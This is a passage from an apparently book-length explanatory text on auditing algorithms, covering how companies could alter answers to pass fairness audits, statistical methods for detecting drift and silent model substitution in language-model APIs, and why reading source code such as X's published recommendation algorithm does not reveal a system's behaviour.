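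The auditor can try to catch this by including some queries whose true answers are already known. If there are k of these, and the company alters m of the n answers, the chance of catching at least one alteration is:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

Here q is the probability that the company can't distinguish a known query from the rest. With q = 1, m/n = 0.025 and k = 50, the chance is 1 − 0.975⁵⁰, or about 72%. With 10 known queries it falls to 22%, and a 95% chance requires 119 known queries. If the company could recognize half of the known queries, the chance with k = 50 would be only 47%.

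The auditor can learn the deployed system's answers by submitting the same cases through the public service beforehand. Godinot and colleagues also suggest asking people to label the cases, but that seems less reliable, because the deployed model itself makes mistakes. The credit models in their experiments were right about 82% of the time, so their genuine outputs would have contradicted correct labels in about 18% of cases.

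### Hiding which queries count

Oblivious auditing prevents the company from learning which answers the auditor will use. The protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate queries.
2. The company answers all of them and commits to the answers.
3. The auditor picks a random sample and looks up those answers by private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted request, and the company computes a reply from its whole table of answers without learning which entry the auditor wanted.
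4. The auditor decrypts the replies and calculates the disparity.

Each lookup takes about a millisecond for a 128-kibibyte table and under four seconds for an 8-gibibyte table. The auditor learns no more of the company's answers than in an ordinary audit of the same size.

Suppose the auditor draws the 1,000 applicants from 5,000 candidates, with 2,500 in each group. To reduce the disparity from 10 points to 5 across the whole set, the company has to change 125 answers. That is still 2.5% of the answers, so the known queries are no more likely to expose it. But the disparity in a random sample will often be a few points higher or lower than in the full set, so a company that stopped at 5 points would fail about half the time. For the best chance of passing, it would have to eliminate the disparity, which takes 250 changes, or 5% of the answers. Fifty known queries would then catch it 92%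 of the time instead of 72%.

Godinot and colleagues simulated companies that needed to hide half of their disparity. With 50 known queries, the chance of catching a company that hid racial disparity in the COMPAS data rose from 68% to 90%. On social media posts labeled for hate speech, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. The disparity in that dataset was less than one percentage point, and the smaller language group made up 8% of the posts.

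The protocol assumes that a regulator can make the company take part and that the candidates resemble the people the system actually judges. It also leaves a large loophole, because the company knows the full candidate set and could answer all 5,000 queries with a fairer model while still using the old one for the public. Only the known queries could expose this, and only if their recorded answers came from the deployed model.

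An honest company can still switch models after it passes the audit. Verma and colleagues show that an auditor who wants an accurate estimate of the current disparity has to give up some protection against a later switch, because the strongest protection comes from checking the people whose decisions the company would have to flip, and they aren't a representative sample. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, the disparity possible after a switch rises from 80 to 89.5 percentage points if the auditor has to check equal numbers from each group and estimate the current disparity to within 5 points.

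### Dishonest auditors and announced metrics

Several auditors can share the work, but some of them may be on the company's side. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies audits in which organizations such as hospitals and employers query a language model with their own confidential cases and share only the totals. In one simulation, the model flagged comments about Christians and Muslims as toxic at rates 23 percentage points apart. Twenty honest auditors measured this gap correctly, but adding two who invented their totals made the model appear fair.

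To defend against dishonest auditors, Biswas and colleagues have every auditor report in rounds, with a fixed number of queries per round, and give less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. Very unfair and moderately unfair models then never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Nearly fair models were harder to judge because a small error could change the verdict. The defense assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate. It also assumes that the platform answers auditors just as it answers regular users, which is often in doubt.

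A platform can also improve its score on a regulator's metric without reducing the harm the metric is meant to track. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, consider a regulator that announces a score for exposure to harmful content, based on an automatic detector. The detector may score two versions of the same harmful post differently, so the platform's score can fall while users see just as much harmful material. They propose giving every version of a post the highest score that any version receives.

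In Burnat and Davidson's example, each harmful post scores at least 0.85 with the remedy. If a platform's average score is 0.20, harmful posts can make up at most 0.20/0.85, or about 24%, of its recommendations. Without the remedy, one version of a harmful post scores only 0.10, so the same calculation gives a useless upper limit of 200%. Burnat and Davidson tested the remedy on invented data rather than on a real platform. It also depends on the regulator correctly identifying which versions are equivalent.

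## Auditing systems that keep changing

An audit can go out of date even if no one deceives the auditor. For example, an employer that rents a language model may not know when the provider changes it. An auditor of such a system has to work out what changed and when, as well as how the system treats people.

### Where a change would show

A system can change in at least six ways, and most of them leave little trace in the source code.

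| Change | Example | Would the source code show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Rotterdam fits its model to new data each year | Often not, because the weights can change while the code stays the same |
| Continual learning (updating a model from new data after deployment) | Google's ad system learns which ad texts attract clicks | The code shows how the system learns, but not what it has learned so far |
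| Silent version update | A provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name | Not in the code of the company that rents the model |
| Changed settings | An employer raises the cutoff score from 60 to 70 | Not if the cutoff is in the configuration |
| Simultaneous experiments | Instacart shows different prices to different groups of shoppers | The code may show that experiments are possible, but usually not which ones are running |
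| A shift in the users | More fluent speakers apply for a job | No, because the system itself is the same |

Even an owner who can read all the code may miss a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made the answers of its Claude models worse. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model, yet they went unnoticed for weeks. On three occasions that same year, the chatbot Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. Comparing Grok's weights before and after would have shown no difference.

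A disparity can change when the users change, even if the system stays the same. The résumé tool described earlier, which ignored names but favored fluent applicants, had a gap of 12 percentage points. If the share of fluent applicants in the less fluent group rises from 40% to 60%, the gap falls to 6 points. An auditor who resubmits a fixed set of applications would get the same results as before, and could conclude that the applicants had changed and not the tool.

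### An average that describes neither version

Suppose an auditor tests a résumé tool for four weeks. In each fortnight the auditor submits applications for 1,000 people from each of two groups, and the tool accepts about half. The disparity is 2 percentage points for the first two weeks. The employer then installs an update, and the disparity rises to 10 points. If the auditor doesn't know about the update and pools the results, the estimate will be about:

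(2 + 10) / 2 = 6 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 9 points and contains neither version's true disparity. Collecting more data at the same rate would narrow the interval, but still around the wrong number. The estimate also depends on when the tests are run. With 80% of the applications in the first fortnight, it would be 3.6 points and the tool would pass a 5-point limit, but with 80% in the second, it would be 8.4 points and the tool would fail.

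If equal numbers of real people applied in each fortnight, the 6-point figure is the average disparity over the month. But a regulator can't use it to determine whether the tool now in use complies with the limit.

Splitting the results by fortnight gives estimates of about 2 and 10 points, each with a margin of error of about 4.4 points, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. However, the auditor has to know which date to split on. Weekly estimates would have margins of about 6 points, so a jump from one week to the next could easily be noise. If the employer ran both versions at once, each on half of the applicants, splitting by date wouldn't help, because every week would show a disparity of about 6 points.

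### Keeping the versions apart

The most direct remedy is to store a frozen snapshot of each version, including its code, weights and configuration. The auditor can then run the old and new versions on the same cases, but the statistics still need care. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) simulated such comparisons and checked how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true change in disparity. Intervals calculated with one standard method contained it 92.20% of the time, and those calculated with another only 84.55%. They warn that a method that gives more conclusive results is not necessarily more reliable.

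A version identifier attached to every decision would let the auditor in the four-week example split the results on the right day and separate the results of two versions running at once. But an identifier helps only if it changes whenever the system does. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two ways a rented model can change under the same name. The provider may keep the model but alter its safety filters or default settings, or it may replace the model entirely. The response the customer receives contains no notice of either change.

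Auditors who can't get snapshots or trustworthy identifiers can repeat a fixed set of reference queries. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) did this with material from more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages and found that language models' refusals changed over time, under policies that companies often don't disclose.

The auditor's own tools can change too. Kaplan and colleagues used ChatGPT to decide which TikTok videos were on topic, and many companies use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. If the grades fall, either the answers have become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of answers that people have already graded, so that any shift in the judge's grades for that set must come from the judge. In Li's experiments, this method detected a switch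 between two versions of Google's Gemini in all 60 runs.

### Auditing by betting

An auditor who monitors a system will want to check the results as they arrive. Repeated checks make ordinary significance tests unreliable, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. When Li applied an ordinary test after every new observation, it raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

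Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that remains valid however often the auditor looks. Imagine a gambler who suspects that a résumé tool favors group 1. She starts with $1. In each round the tool judges one randomly chosen applicant from each group, and her wealth K changes as follows:

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(Y₁ − Y₂))

Y₁ and Y₂ are the decisions about the two applicants, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. She must choose λ, the size of her bet, before she sees the decisions. A negative λ is a bet that the tool favors group 2.

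With λ at 0.2, she gains 20% if the tool accepts only the applicant from group 1 and loses 20% if it accepts only the applicant from group 2. If it treats both the same way, she keeps what she has. Two wins, a tie and a loss would take her from $1 to $1.20, then $1.44, $1.44 and $1.15.

If the tool accepts both groups at the same rate, wins and losses are equally likely, and no betting strategy can make the auditor's wealth grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that her wealth ever reaches $20 to at most 5%. If she reports a disparity only when it does, her chance of a false alarm is also at most 5%, even if she checks every result and stops whenever she chooses.

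If the tool accepts 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 2, she wins about 30% of the rounds and loses about 20%. She would typically need about 300 rounds to reach $20. If the rates are 51% and 49%, bets of this size would usually lose money, because a 20% gain followed by a 20% loss turns $1 into 96 cents. Chugg and colleagues therefore use a rule that sets each bet based on earlier results. Even with the best possible bets, reaching $20 with a 2-point disparity would take about 7,500 rounds.

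To allow for a tolerance of 5 points, the auditor subtracts 0.05 from the difference between the decisions, so a tie now costs the gambler a little. She divides her money between two games, one for each direction, and the auditor reports a violation if her stake in either game grows 40-fold. In the four-week example, she could expect no profit in the first fortnight. After the update, she would need about 1,500 rounds to reach that multiple, but the second fortnight has only 1,000. A single conventional test of the second fortnight would have about a 70% chance of finding the violation, but the auditor would have to know in advance when the update would happen.

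The betting test can also detect a disparity that begins partway through an audit. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. Their test generally caught the switch sooner than a conventional test corrected for repeated looks at the data. However, it is not guaranteed to catch a temporary disparity.

A sequential test saves more queries when the system's disparity is further from the limit. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested models that predict people's incomes, with a limit of 5 points. They used a different sequential test, whose error rates are not exactly guaranteed. When the disparity was 17 points, the test needed about 200 queries on average, compared with 4,000 for a fixed test, and was always right. When the disparity was 9 points, it needed about 2,400,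 and more than a quarter of the runs ended without a verdict.

### Measuring drift in deployed models

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of drift, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about the accuracy of random guessing, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task.

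Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, found no evidence of this. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* they argued that a model can have a capability it doesn't display in response to a particular prompt, and that a slightly different prompt could bring it out. The coding test was also flawed. According to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, it checked whether the models' code ran, but not whether the code did what it was supposed to do.

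These criticisms matter less to an auditor than to someone ranking models. If an employer's usual prompt starts to produce different decisions, applicants face a different hiring tool, even if a new prompt would restore the old decisions.

Chen and colleagues compared versions that OpenAI distinguished, while later researchers looked for changes that providers hadn't announced. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared text from commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with text generated from the weights Meta had published. Of 31 endpoints (each a single provider's service for a single model), 11 differed from the published version. In simulations, the test typically caught 77% of altered models with an average of 10 answers per prompt, and each audit of a real endpoint cost less than $1.

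Monitoring has since become much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. Their method was also better at telling changed models from unchanged ones, scoring 0.915 compared with 0.670 and 0.878 for the older methods, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

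The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, many of them for months, and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Two of the providers they contacted replied, but neither would give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the endpoints on a large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs.

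Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues' 2026 method needs only the text a model returns. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same answer. Hourly monitoring with this method would cost about $2.20 a year for a score of 0.9, while the closest text-only alternative would cost $67 for 0.88. Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints. In one case, the provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

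Substitution is harder to detect if a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. In the earlier example of a company diverting 5% of applications, an auditor comparing acceptance rates had to send about 400,000 applications to each system. A model's full answer contains much more information than a yes-or-no decision. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It adjusts for differences in settings among honest providers and then counts the answers that remain very surprising.

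With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 in API charges, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, so the test doesn't work for closed models.

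Resellers are a particular risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. Eleven failed a check designed to identify the model from its answers. On a set of medical questions, one Gemini model scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that an endpoint that passes once may not pass later.

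### How long a result remains useful

Facchini measured how quickly audited models change or become unavailable. In September 2025 he asked language models to decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and he repeated the audit in September and October 2026. By then, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the service he used. The fourth kept its name and still favored founders from elite universities, but only about four fifths as strongly. Every model tested on any of the three dates showed the same preference, so the first audit still indicated the direction of the bias, though it was a poor guide to its size.

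Repeating an old audit can be difficult. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues spent about nine person-months rerunning sock puppet studies of TikTok from more than three years earlier (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). One of those studies had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but the new audit found that watching videos had the most influence. A change in TikTok's algorithm may not fully explain the difference, because the follow button didn't seem to work on the website used for the new tests, and choosing a different measure could produce completely different findings.

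Results like these support the objection that a snapshot audit is out of date by the time it is published. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that reports can become stale within days or weeks. The objection is strong when a company uses an old result to vouch for its current system. New York City accepts a hiring-tool audit for up to a year, but Facchini found that the notice model providers promise before making changes ranges from none to six months.

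The objection is much weaker when an audit examines past decisions. If a tool discriminated in March, an update in April doesn't undo its decisions, and an audit tied to the March version is evidence of who was responsible for them. An old audit also provides a baseline for measuring change. Without the 2025 figures, Facchini could not have shown that the preference had shrunk. An audit of a system that changes slowly, such as the French benefits agency's new model, can remain useful for years.

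Re-audit schedules should reflect these differences. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest, such as an API's behavior, and less frequent reviews of the rest. Facchini wants changes to the model to trigger new audits, rather than a fixed schedule. Continuous human review is expensive because auditors have to commit staff, and developers have to host them and manage the security risks (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

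Monitoring a model with a few reference queries, and doing a full audit when the answers change, needs fewer queries than repeating the full audit each time. The monitoring can't show whether a change affected the disparity, so the full audit is still necessary. It also won't detect a change in who uses the system, which is a reason to keep some audits on a fixed schedule.

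## Why reading source code often does not show what a system does

People who distrust an algorithm often ask its owner to publish the source code. Kroll and colleagues argue that this is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. A company can often keep its rule secret and still use commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to show that it applied the same rule to everyone. Reading the code is often not enough because programs are long and hard to understand, and their behavior depends on data and other software. Some programs also make random choices, and nobody can tell from the code alone whether it produced a particular decision.

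Sandvig and colleagues had objected to code audits on similar grounds in 2014. A platform's algorithm is usually too complex to interpret by reading, its results depend on each user's data, and publishing it would help spammers game it.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their connections. A visitor's computer could send the website's server a short message and ask for it back. The computer also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL didn't check. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was thousands of characters long, and receive the word followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords.

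The error got through OpenSSL's review process and then stayed for two years in code that anyone could read. Kroll and colleagues add that even the best commercial tools for finding this class of error missed it, because its structure differed slightly from what the tools' designers had expected.

Deliberate faults can be harder to find than honest mistakes. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write code that looks innocent but does something harmful, such as miscounting votes. In a real case, someone added unauthorized code to security devices made by Juniper, and it went unnoticed for years despite expert review.

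Heartbleed is better evidence about audits meant to rule out every dangerous mistake, which require a reader to consider every line and every possible input, than about audits that check one specific thing. A reader who wants to know whether an insurer's program reads the birthplace field has to trace only one variable, which is much easier unless a programmer has tried to hide its use. Tracing the variable still wouldn't show how much birthplace changes the price.

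### Data, surroundings and chance

If an employer published all the source code of its résumé-screening tool, a reader would still lack the cutoff score and the learned weights, so they wouldn't know whom the tool accepts. If the tool also learns from each decision, its rule may change before anyone has finished analyzing it.

Kroll and colleagues note that the same code can behave differently on different computers, depending on what other software is installed. In some programming languages, including PHP, the meaning of certain statements depends on a settings file. Some programs draw random samples using the time of day as a starting point, so a second run produces a different sample.

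Random choices make it hard to check a decision even when the code is simple. The US State Department uses a lottery to allocate a limited number of visas. If it published a program that gave each applicant a random number and awarded visas to the lowest numbers, readers could agree that the program was fair, but they couldn't confirm the winners, because running it again would produce different ones. They could repeat the draw with a recorded seed (the random number generator's starting value), but only if the designers had planned for it.

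Applicants cannot be sure from source code alone that the published program is the one that judged them. Disclosure would also have to include the inputs and the full operating environment, including any other software on the computer that could have changed the program's behavior.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Better tools for reading code can't remove these difficulties entirely. According to Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given nontrivial behavioral property. A property is behavioral if it depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, and nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. One example is sometimes giving different scores to a man and a woman with identical résumés.

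The proof relies on a result from the 1930s by the mathematician Alan Turing. He showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose someone had a perfect bias checker and wanted to know whether some program Q ever finishes. They could write a résumé tool that works as follows:

1. The tool runs Q.
2. If Q finishes, the tool gives every man a score of 1 and every woman a score of 0.

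If Q finishes, the tool is biased. If Q runs forever, the tool never scores anyone, so it never treats men and women differently. The checker's verdict on the tool would therefore show whether Q finishes. Since this works for any Q, a perfect bias checker could determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

The theorem limits testing as well as reading code. Any procedure that examines the code, runs it on chosen inputs, or does both will fail for some programs, so the theorem is no reason to prefer black-box audits to code review.

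It also doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program. For instance, a reader of the French benefits agency's models can be certain that adding a characteristic with a positive weight, with everything else unchanged, raises any household's score. If a program has 20 yes-or-no inputs, an auditor can test all the roughly one million combinations. Rotterdam's model, however, had 315 inputs. Even if they had all been yes-or-no, the number of combinations would have had 95 digits.

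For larger programs, specialists can use software verification, which proves mathematically that a program has some property for all inputs. Researchers have verified an entire operating system, and the aviation industry uses related methods to make sure that guidance software doesn't crash. Verification is much easier if the programmers planned for it. For instance, some programming languages make the kind of mistake that caused Heartbleed impossible.

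Verification takes a lot of work, though, and it shows only that a program meets its specification, which might require rejecting people by postcode.

### What X has published

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation algorithm, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Its releases show how much outsiders can learn from the code of a large commercial system.

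The first release, on March 31, 2023, covered the "For You" feed. The company withheld the training data and the model weights, and its announcement, quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), cited users' safety and privacy. Twitter explained that a neural network with about 48 million parameters ranked the posts. The network predicted how likely a user was to like a post, reply to it and so on, and the program combined the predictions:

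Score = sum of (ranking weight × predicted probability) over all the actions

People at Twitter chose the ranking weights, unlike the network's own weights, which it learned from data. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, considered the ranking weights the most important thing Twitter had revealed. But Twitter adjusted them often, so it stored them outside the code and had to publish them separately.

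The weights in Twitter's recommendation algorithm also changed quickly. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets. An updated list in landian.news' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* put the figure at 13.5. Narayanan noted that Twitter had already revised the file once, so the company had probably halved the weight.

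The code did show that Twitter doubled the scores of paying subscribers' posts for non-followers and quadrupled them for followers. Subscribers' reach didn't necessarily grow by the same factors, because a higher score changes who sees a post, and those people's reactions change later predictions. Only the company could measure the overall effect.

Some readers misread Twitter's code. Messing describes claims that Twitter was demoting posts about Ukraine, when the code in question was for Spaces, an audio product. Others thought that settings for retrieving posts were the ones that ranked the feed. The code did label posts by the company's owner, Elon Musk, and by prominent Democrats and Republicans, but Messing found that it used these labels to measure how product changes affected each group. The researcher Gregor Wiedemann later said in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that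 earlier versions had revealed a preference for Musk's posts, but measuring how often a system shows someone's posts isn't evidence that it favors them.

In January 2026 X published new code in a separate repository. The ranking model was now a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, adapted from X's language model Grok. X wrote that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules. The model predicted 15 kinds of action based on what a user had previously liked, shared or replied to.

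In some respects, this release contained less than the one in 2023. Engadget reports that X withheld the ranking weights "for security reasons". PPC Land (2026) found no trained model, no training data and nothing about how the system ranks ads, although Musk had promised the code for advertising posts. The documentation described the code as representative of the internal model except for certain optimizations, so readers could study only an approximation of that model.

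Like the new system, the 2023 system ranked posts by predicted actions, according to accounts by Twitter and Narayanan. This contradicts one researcher's statement to Engadget that the 2023 system had counted a post's actual likes and shares. Both versions combined a learned model with ranking weights chosen by people. The new version relied much less on hand-designed inputs and rules, so more of its behavior depended on training. As Wiedemann points out, a model can learn that angry posts hold people's attention, and so promote them, without any line of code that favors anger.

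On May 15, 2026, X added code that outsiders could run from start to finish, a module for placing ads, and tools for classifying posts. X (2026) also supplied what it called a "mini" version of the trained model, with just two layers. Tests of this small model could mislead researchers about the model that served real users. The documentation still gave the scoring formula without the values of the ranking weights.

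### The August 2026 release

X then published much of what critics had asked for. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added the working ranking weights and the code that filters posts on August 13. PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat* cites a TechCrunch estimate that the published code became 10 to 15 times larger.

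*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author used AI to read the code, lists some of the weights. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234. The formula multiplies these weights by predicted probabilities, not by the number of likes or reports a post has received. People on X were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

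Suppose the model gives a user a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. Counting only these three actions, the score is:

0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.077

For another user, the chance of a report might be 0.1%, with the other two chances unchanged. The score then falls to −0.134, and the post drops below every post with a positive score. The code and ranking weights are the same for both users, and the difference comes entirely from the trained model's predictions. A reader who knows all the ranking weights therefore still can't tell who will see the post.

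The published values also keep changing. Mick, an X user who follows the releases with the help of an AI model, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X changed the weight for "not interested" four times between August and about the end of November, from −43.2 to −55.72. He also found new code that can stop posts that fish for replies from earning points for them. The code's final switch isn't public, so he could only guess that X had turned it on.

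Musk promised in July to publish X's entire codebase. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, notes that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk also said he would invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches the published code, which publishing the code cannot show by itself.

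### A code-level audit of X

In *A Code-Level Audit of X* (November 2026), Bekavac and Mayer tried to find out how much an outsider can learn by reading source code systematically. They cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, of which only one, a study of news apps, inspected source code.

The researchers examined the version that X published in September 2025, which updated the 2023 repository and added Grok to moderation, labeling and ranking. They didn't analyze the 2026 repository, because they had started their work before it came out and X's help pages still referred to the older one. Their findings therefore don't show how much the August release would have helped them.

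The 2025 repository has about 615,000 lines of code, spread over dozens of services. X acknowledges that it lacks the top-level files needed to build the whole system, so outsiders can't simply run it. Bekavac and Mayer judged that reading every line was unrealistic and would still miss most of what determines the feed, including learned weights, settings and the instructions given to Grok. They worked from the top down instead:

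1. They used X's public statements to list the components worth inspecting.
2. They began with the code that assembles a user's feed and followed its connections to each of those components.
3. They checked that the feed still used each component and set aside any that it didn't.
4. They traced each piece of information a component used back to its origin, or to the point where the trail left the published code.
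5. They classified each component by how much of it they could inspect.

The classification has four levels. Components at the first level are fully inspectable because the release contains both their logic and their values. At the second level, the logic is visible, but X sets the values elsewhere. At the third, a reader can see the code call an outside service or model but can't see how that service or model produces its answer. Components at the fourth level, the least inspectable, appear only as names.

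X's published code does not show all the values that its running system uses to rank posts. For example, the code multiplies a reply's score by 0.75 because it is a reply, and by 0.75 again if the user doesn't follow its author, leaving 56% of the original score. But these multipliers are default values, which X can override in the running system. The original score comes from an unpublished model and 30 ranking weights, all of which default to zero. Every post would score zero with those default weights, so X must use different ones.

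Bekavac and Mayer found 13 "dead-ends", where code that the feed uses depends on something missing from the release:

| Missing from the release | Dead-ends | What a reader can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| Two ranking models | 2 | How the models score a post |
| Values of the 30 ranking weights, and the on/off switches | 2 | Which actions X rewards and which components run |
| Grok's instructions, label definitions and topic codes | 3 | Why a post counts as spam or low quality |
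| Services and settings behind the interest and reputation scores | 2 | How a user's interests and an author's reputation affect ranking |
| Sources of "evergreen" posts and videos | 2 | Why some content can get extra ways to reach users |
| Source of the gold, gray and legacy verification marks | 1 | How accounts get these marks |
| The product behind the video carousel | 1 | How X selects the videos |

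The check for unused components prevented some false findings. The release still contained parts of the 2023 system that the 2025 feed no longer used, and these referred to 36 settings that the release didn't define. One of them had let posts by verified authors reach strangers without the usual endorsement from someone in the stranger's network. A reader who skipped this check could have accused X of a practice that the 2025 code no longer carried out.

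Bekavac and Mayer could still establish that the released code drops every post older than 48 hours from the main ranking process. They also found that the explicit boosts for paying subscribers are gone or sit in code that no longer runs. However, the ranking model still receives an author's subscriber status and might use it to raise or lower a score.

They also found that Grok can label posts as politically left, right or neutral. A programmer wrote in a comment that the label is only for measurement, and nothing in the released ranking code uses it. But the system can log how many posts with each label it showed a particular user. The logging is off by default, and the code can't show whether X turned it on or whether any unpublished system uses the results. A black-box audit would probably never have found this label, because it doesn't change the feed.

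The code can't show whether the feed favors one political side. Bekavac and Mayer cite a sock puppet audit that found a right-leaning bias in new accounts' default feeds before the 2024 US presidential election. Reading the code could help narrow down the cause of such a bias, for example to the sources of the posts or the ranking weights.

Their findings apply to the published code and not necessarily to the running system. Musk said in 2023 that the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the public repository received only two substantial updates between then and September 2025. Even if X released Grok's instructions and weights, running Grok again on the same post could produce a different label, so an auditor would also need the labels X had stored.

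Bekavac and Mayer turn each dead end into a specific request that researchers could make under the Digital Services Act. For example, they suggest asking X for the scores of matched posts with subscriber status switched on and off, to find out whether that status matters. This would be a paired test of the ranking model, which an auditor who hadn't read the code might not have known to request.

### What reading adds to testing

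Kroll and colleagues accept that reading code can reveal what data a program takes in, what kind of output it produces and where it treats some inputs differently from others. It can also make tests more efficient. If an insurer's code puts drivers into three age bands and treats everyone in a band alike, a tester needs to try only three ages instead of sixty. If the code contains a special rule for one postcode, the tester can try that postcode, which a random sample would probably miss.

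"Accountable Algorithms" calls black-box audits the least powerful way to evaluate software. It recommends designing systems that can prove they followed the rules, because adding such proof afterward is much harder.

Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, replied in the same law review's online edition with *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017). She agreed that transparency has limits but argued that audits of outcomes remain essential. Even if a company proves that it applied the same rule to everyone, the rule can still disadvantage one group in ways its designers didn't foresee.

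Kim also disagreed about *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam after seeing that white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. Kroll and colleagues saw the ruling as a reason to prevent discrimination at the design stage, since an employer that corrects its results afterward may be breaking the law. Kim argued that the ruling doesn't stop an employer from auditing its algorithm and changing it for future applicants.

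## Why a neural network's decisions cannot be read from its code

A neural network's code describes a series of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. The weights determine what those calculations produce, so without the trained model, readers of X's ranking code couldn't tell which posts the system favors.

*Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) discusses a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains and runs a small GPT, the type of language model behind ChatGPT, in about 200 lines of Python. In his opening comment, Karpathy calls the file "the complete algorithm" and everything else "just efficiency". Training one copy of the program on recipes and another on court judgments would produce two models that write very different things, even though their code is the same.

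Large models have the same imbalance. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A person who read one weight every second would need more than 21,000 years to finish. The program that defines the model has only 421 lines, while the weights fill 163 files, according to the file list in Hugging Face's *Duplicate from deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3*. The program also relies on software libraries with much more code, but these do general-purpose arithmetic for many other programs. The same folder contains settings files for models with 16 billion, 236 billion and 671 billion weights, so the 421 lines don't even determine the model's size.

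### A network worked by hand

Suppose an employer uses a tiny network to decide whom to interview. It has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. The first, p, is 1 if the applicant lives in a certain group of postcodes, and the second, t, is 1 if the applicant stayed in their last job for a long time. Between the inputs and the score are two units, h₁ and h₂, which hold intermediate results:

h₁ = max(0, p + t)

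h₂ = max(0, p + t − 1)

score = h₁ − 2h₂

The "max" replaces any negative number with zero. An applicant with p = 1 and t = 1 gets h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so the score is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. The employer interviews anyone who scores at least 1.

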